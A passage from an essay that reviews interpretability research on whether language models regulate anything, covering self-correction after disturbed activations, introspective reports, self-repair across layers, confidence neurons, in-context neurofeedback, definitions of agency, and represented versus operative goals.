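The model started again in 7.4% of 4,877 such trials, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of trials. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without the disturbance.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the signal behind the restarts by comparing the model's activations on answers that matched their questions and on shuffled answers that didn't. They picked out 26 features that differed. In trials where the model corrected itself, these features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in baseline trials, and their activity declined once the correction began. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while setting random features to zero didn't reduce it.

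This comes closer to the four criteria than the rhyme experiments do. The regulated variable is how well the text fits the question, the disturbance continues throughout, some features change when the text goes off topic, and switching them off makes correction rarer. But the regulation is very weak, because the model corrects only about one in 26 off-topic answers. Three quarters of the restarts still occurred with the 26 features switched off, so either other parts of the network produce most restarts or other parts take over when these features are off.

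It is also unclear how much the model detects about its own internal state. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always succeeded. The disturbed model tried in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those. So a model can detect the problem by reading the text. This could still be regulation, since a thermostat also works by measuring the room rather than itself. But it weakens the idea that the restarts come from the model monitoring its own activations.

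Recovery after a restart is harder to explain by the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues had the disturbed model continue from either its own correction or an on-topic passage of the same length. Measured against starting with no passage, the model's own correction led to 2.1 times as much improvement as the on-topic passage. Recent on-topic words therefore explain about half of the recovery, and something else about the model's state seems to explain the rest.

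A model can also write the words of a correction without successfully correcting itself. After McKenzie and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on artificial examples of self-correction, it restarted more often but no more successfully. A reader who counted phrases such as "wait, that's not right" would overestimate how well the model regulates its text.

Even in the large model, these results don't require a prediction. The 26 features might respond directly to a mismatch between question and answer, without comparing the answer to an expected one. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence that a model compares its output with something it had expected. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.1, a larger Anthropic model. Researchers showed it a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in a random word as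 its answer. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said the word was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if they had added the word's activation pattern to its activations while it was reading the sentence. Adding the pattern after the answer had no such effect.

So the model's judgement depends partly on an earlier internal state that works like an expectation of its own answer. Altering that state changes whether the model treats the answer as a deviation, which meets the last criterion. But the model comments on the deviation only when asked, and to regulate its answers it would also have to change them.

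Other experiments have found similar signals. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues added patterns for concepts to models' activations and asked the models whether they detected anything. The models often detected the patterns and never reported one when none had been added. They did best in the role of an assistant, so Macar and colleagues infer that post-training mostly brings out the ability. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces such reports to internal components, a gate and a router, which affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where it says the disturbance occurred. A model must detect its own state to regulate it, but being able to report that state isn't enough for regulation.

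Nobody adds concepts to a model's activations during ordinary training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* points out that the mechanism that detects an added concept must therefore have developed for some other purpose. On the selected-effects account, detecting added concepts isn't the mechanism's function, however well it does so.

### Repairing damage and adjusting confidence

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported what looked like regulation within a single pass through a language model's layers. When they removed the contribution of one attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, later layers often changed their own contributions in a way that made up for part of what was removed. They also found that some late layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. The model's developers had not randomly switched off parts of the network during training, so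 it had never needed to recover from this kind of damage.

That second finding could explain some of the repair. Suppose earlier layers give a token a score of 10, and a late layer always subtracts 40% of the score it receives, leaving 6. If a researcher removes half of the earlier contribution, the late layer receives 5, subtracts 2 and leaves 3. Had it still subtracted 4, only 1 would have been left, so the late layer seems to have repaired 2 of the 5 points lost. But the layer applied the same rule both times, with no mechanism for keeping the score at 6, and the final score fell by half, just as the earlier contribution did.

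In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair in other models to the normalisation before the final scores, and found that the amount of repair varied a lot between inputs. Self-repair thus involves a disturbance and partial compensation, but the compensation doesn't seem to come from one mechanism or to require predicting what the missing part would have done.

Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that change a model's confidence in its next token. Some of these neurons write to directions in the activations that have almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. But they make the activations larger, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. If such a neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 1 and 0 and the probabilities become about 0.73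 and 0.27, so the model still favours the same token but with less confidence.

When a text repeats itself, a model's confidence in its next prediction can become very high, and Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons then lower it. This limits the penalty if the repetition stops. The neurons could be regulating confidence or responding only to the repetition. To find out, a researcher could raise the model's confidence directly in a text with no repetition. If the neurons then lowered it, they would be responding to confidence, but if they did nothing, they would more likely be responding to repetition.

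### Thinking about aquariums on request

A prompt can also set an internal quantity. In another experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, researchers asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated subject, such as aquariums. They measured the cosine similarity between the models' activations and the direction associated with that subject. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

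On average, the subject was more strongly present in the activations when the prompt asked the model to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect. Sentences that mentioned the subject without giving an instruction, such as the user saying he does or doesn't often think about aquariums, had little or no effect. In Opus 4.1, the subject faded from the activations by the last layer, so it hardly affected the words the model wrote. In older models, some of it remained at that layer.

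*Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes this as a highly imperfect ability to regulate internal representations, which claims too much in the sense of regulation used here. Nobody disturbed the representation, and it rose and fell sharply from one token to the next, so the model doesn't appear to have been holding it steady. In most models, the subject's representation also stayed above its usual level when the prompt said not to think about the subject. But according to *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), a broader study by Kowalski and colleagues (2026) found that models told not to think about a subject do bring its representation back to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. A stricter test would tell the model not to think about aquariums, then add the pattern for aquariums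 and see whether later layers or tokens reduced it.

Neurofeedback gives the model information about its own deviations. In the original technique, from human neuroscience, a person watches a display driven by her brain activity and learns to change that activity. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted this to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They gave a model sentences with labels that depended on its own activations, then asked it to produce a particular label, which it could often do. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could work out from the examples which sentences get which label, without access to its activations. When they ruled this out, they found no reliable control.

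To test both possibilities, Baldelli and colleagues computed 42 scores from a model's activations, most of them hard to guess from the text. After each sentence, they showed the model its score and asked it to push the score as high or as low as possible. When Gemma-4-31B wrote its own sentences, it moved its scores by about 24 points after 20 turns, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a 100-point range. But the scores moved about as much when another equally skilled model wrote the sentences. The models seem to have learned which sentences raise or lower the scores, as anyone who saw the scores could.

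Baldelli and colleagues then made the model repeat the same sentence at every turn. Its activations could still change, because they depend on the whole conversation and not just the current sentence. They compared conversations that showed real scores with others that showed random numbers, and calculated

D = (H_real − H_random) − (L_real − L_random)

where H is the average score when the model has to raise it and L the average when it has to lower it. If real scores raised the activation score by 1.5 points under the first instruction and by 0.5 under the second, D would be 1. The subtraction removes any drift that is the same under both instructions. After 30 turns, D had reached 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 1.1 in the related Qwen3.6-27B, but only 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models it stayed within 0.2 of zero.

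Showing a model random scores removes its feedback, like disconnecting a thermostat's thermometer. Since D depends on the difference between real and random scores, the three models must have been using the real ones. That is good evidence for a signal and for a change that depends on it, though both are small. However, pushing a score as far as possible is different from keeping it near a target. Researchers could test for the latter by asking a model to hold its score at 60 and then disturbing its activations.

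The signal also reaches the model from outside. Baldelli and colleagues' software measures the activations and writes the score into the conversation, so the system that would do the regulating includes that software. Similarly, if a person can slow her pulse only while watching a monitor, we would hesitate to say that her body regulates its pulse this way by itself.

### Agents that would adapt

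For a variable outside the network, such as a hall's temperature, one could ask whether the model responds to disturbances, or whether it would respond if its own actions began to have different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on the second question, proposing that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

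Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice changes so that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse with enough trials to learn this will start trying to go left, which makes it an agent by this definition. A clockwork mouse that always heads right does equally well on the original ice but wouldn't adapt.

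The change in the ice has to last long enough for the mouse to learn. If the ice changes without warning on a single trial, a real mouse will also head right, so that trial can't distinguish the two. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate changes that a system can take into account when it settles on a policy from changes made after its policy is fixed.

Kenton and colleagues then consider a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would have produced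 a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy, once fixed, generally isn't.

An ordinary thermostat can regulate a room without being an agent in this sense. It regulates by responding when the temperature changes, but to be an agent it would have to respond when the effect of its own switch changes. So a model's predictions could still be for control even if the model doesn't meet the definition.

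The definition also makes history relevant, because it counts the process that created the model. For example, suppose developers have trained a language model with rewards for keeping a hall at 20 °C. If the heater had cooled the hall instead, training would have favoured the opposite commands. A model that has only gone through pre-training would have had the same weights either way, because its training text didn't depend on the heater. So even if both models give the same commands and keep the hall equally warm, only the first has a training process that would have adapted to a different heater. If an engineer chose the second model and connected it to the heater, she is part of the process that created the controller, and she would have adapted too.

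Kenton and colleagues ask what a controller's makers or its training would have done in other circumstances, whereas on the selected-effects account, a controller's function depends on why people actually kept it. The two accounts usually agree, because a process that keeps controllers for warming halls would normally have kept different ones if those had warmed the halls instead. They could differ if a company had tested only one controller, kept it because it warmed the hall, and had no alternative. The company could not then have replaced it with one that suited the altered heater.

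It is also harder to say what counts as fixed in a language model, because its prompt can include a record of earlier commands and their results, as in Yokohama. If the record shows that the hall gets colder each time the heater comes on, a capable model might start switching the heater off to warm the hall. One could describe this as a change of policy, or as a single fixed policy that takes the record as input. But the record gives the model the same opportunity to adapt that repeated trials give the mouse, so it would be odd to count the mouse as an agent and exclude the model just because its weights stayed the same. A researcher can test whether the model adapts by reversing the heater's wires and watching what the model does after ten readings.

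### Represented goals and operative goals

A model might also behave like a regulator because it is predicting one. Andreas (2022) proposes in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these representations then influence what it writes next. People write with goals, so a model that infers a writer's goal will be better at predicting her next words.

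Andreas demonstrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of statements, some a different set, and the rest both, despite the contradictions. Each article has one writer, who is never identified in the text. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. A simple readout of the network's activations partway through an article identified the writer's type 98% of the time. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of writer, 89% of what it generated fitted that type. Yet the network as a whole doesn't hold either set of beliefs, since its next article may contradict its last.

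He finds a similar pattern in a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable, although the training data included no star ratings. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. His evidence for desires is less direct. Lin and colleagues (2022) found that a model gave true answers to about 38% of misleading questions with an ordinary prompt and about 58% with one that described a careful professor who wanted to be truthful. This shows that describing a goal changes the output, but it doesn't identify a representation of the goal inside the network.

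Andreas's proposal makes it important to distinguish represented goals from operative ones. A goal is represented if some internal state carries information about what somebody, real or fictional, is trying to achieve. It is operative if the system's own outputs tend to bring the goal about and change when something gets in the way. A novelist who writes about a caretaker obsessed with keeping his hall at 20 °C represents a regulator in detail, but she need not regulate any temperature herself. A language model writing the same story also needs some representation of the caretaker's goal, but the goal is not operative in the model because its outputs don't control the temperature of any hall.

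A system can both represent a regulator and be one, though. Suppose software sends each setting the fictional caretaker chooses to a real heater, and adds the real thermometer's readings to the story. The caretaker responds to a cold reading by turning up the heat, and the hall stays warm. His goal now operates in the system made up of the model, the software and the hall, even though the model may be doing exactly what it did when it was writing fiction. Altering the state that represents his target would change the settings in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal whether the model was only writing fiction or helping to heat a real hall.

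An experiment could distinguish a model that only predicts the caretaker from one in which a warm hall is the operative goal. Suppose the story says that the caretaker wants the hall at 20 °C but wrongly believes that low numbers on the dial mean more heat, while the record of settings and temperatures clearly shows that high numbers heat the hall. On a cold evening, the first model should choose 1, as the caretaker would, and the second should choose 9. If the model chose 9, researchers could replace the temperatures in the record with random ones, as Baldelli and colleagues did with their scores, and see whether the advantage of real readings disappeared. They could also open a window to check that the model compensates, then suppress the state that predicts the next temperature to see whether the compensation depends on it.

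A model might choose 9 because it was predicting what someone else would do, such as a competent engineer who reads the record and corrects the caretaker. This is a real possibility because developers train chatbots to play a helpful assistant. Researchers could give the engineer a false belief as well, but the model might always fall back on some character who gets the setting right. Its predictions of that character would then keep the hall warm despite draughts and changes to the wiring. Anyone who still said the model was merely predicting a regulator would have to base that claim on something other than its present behaviour, such as what its training had rewarded.
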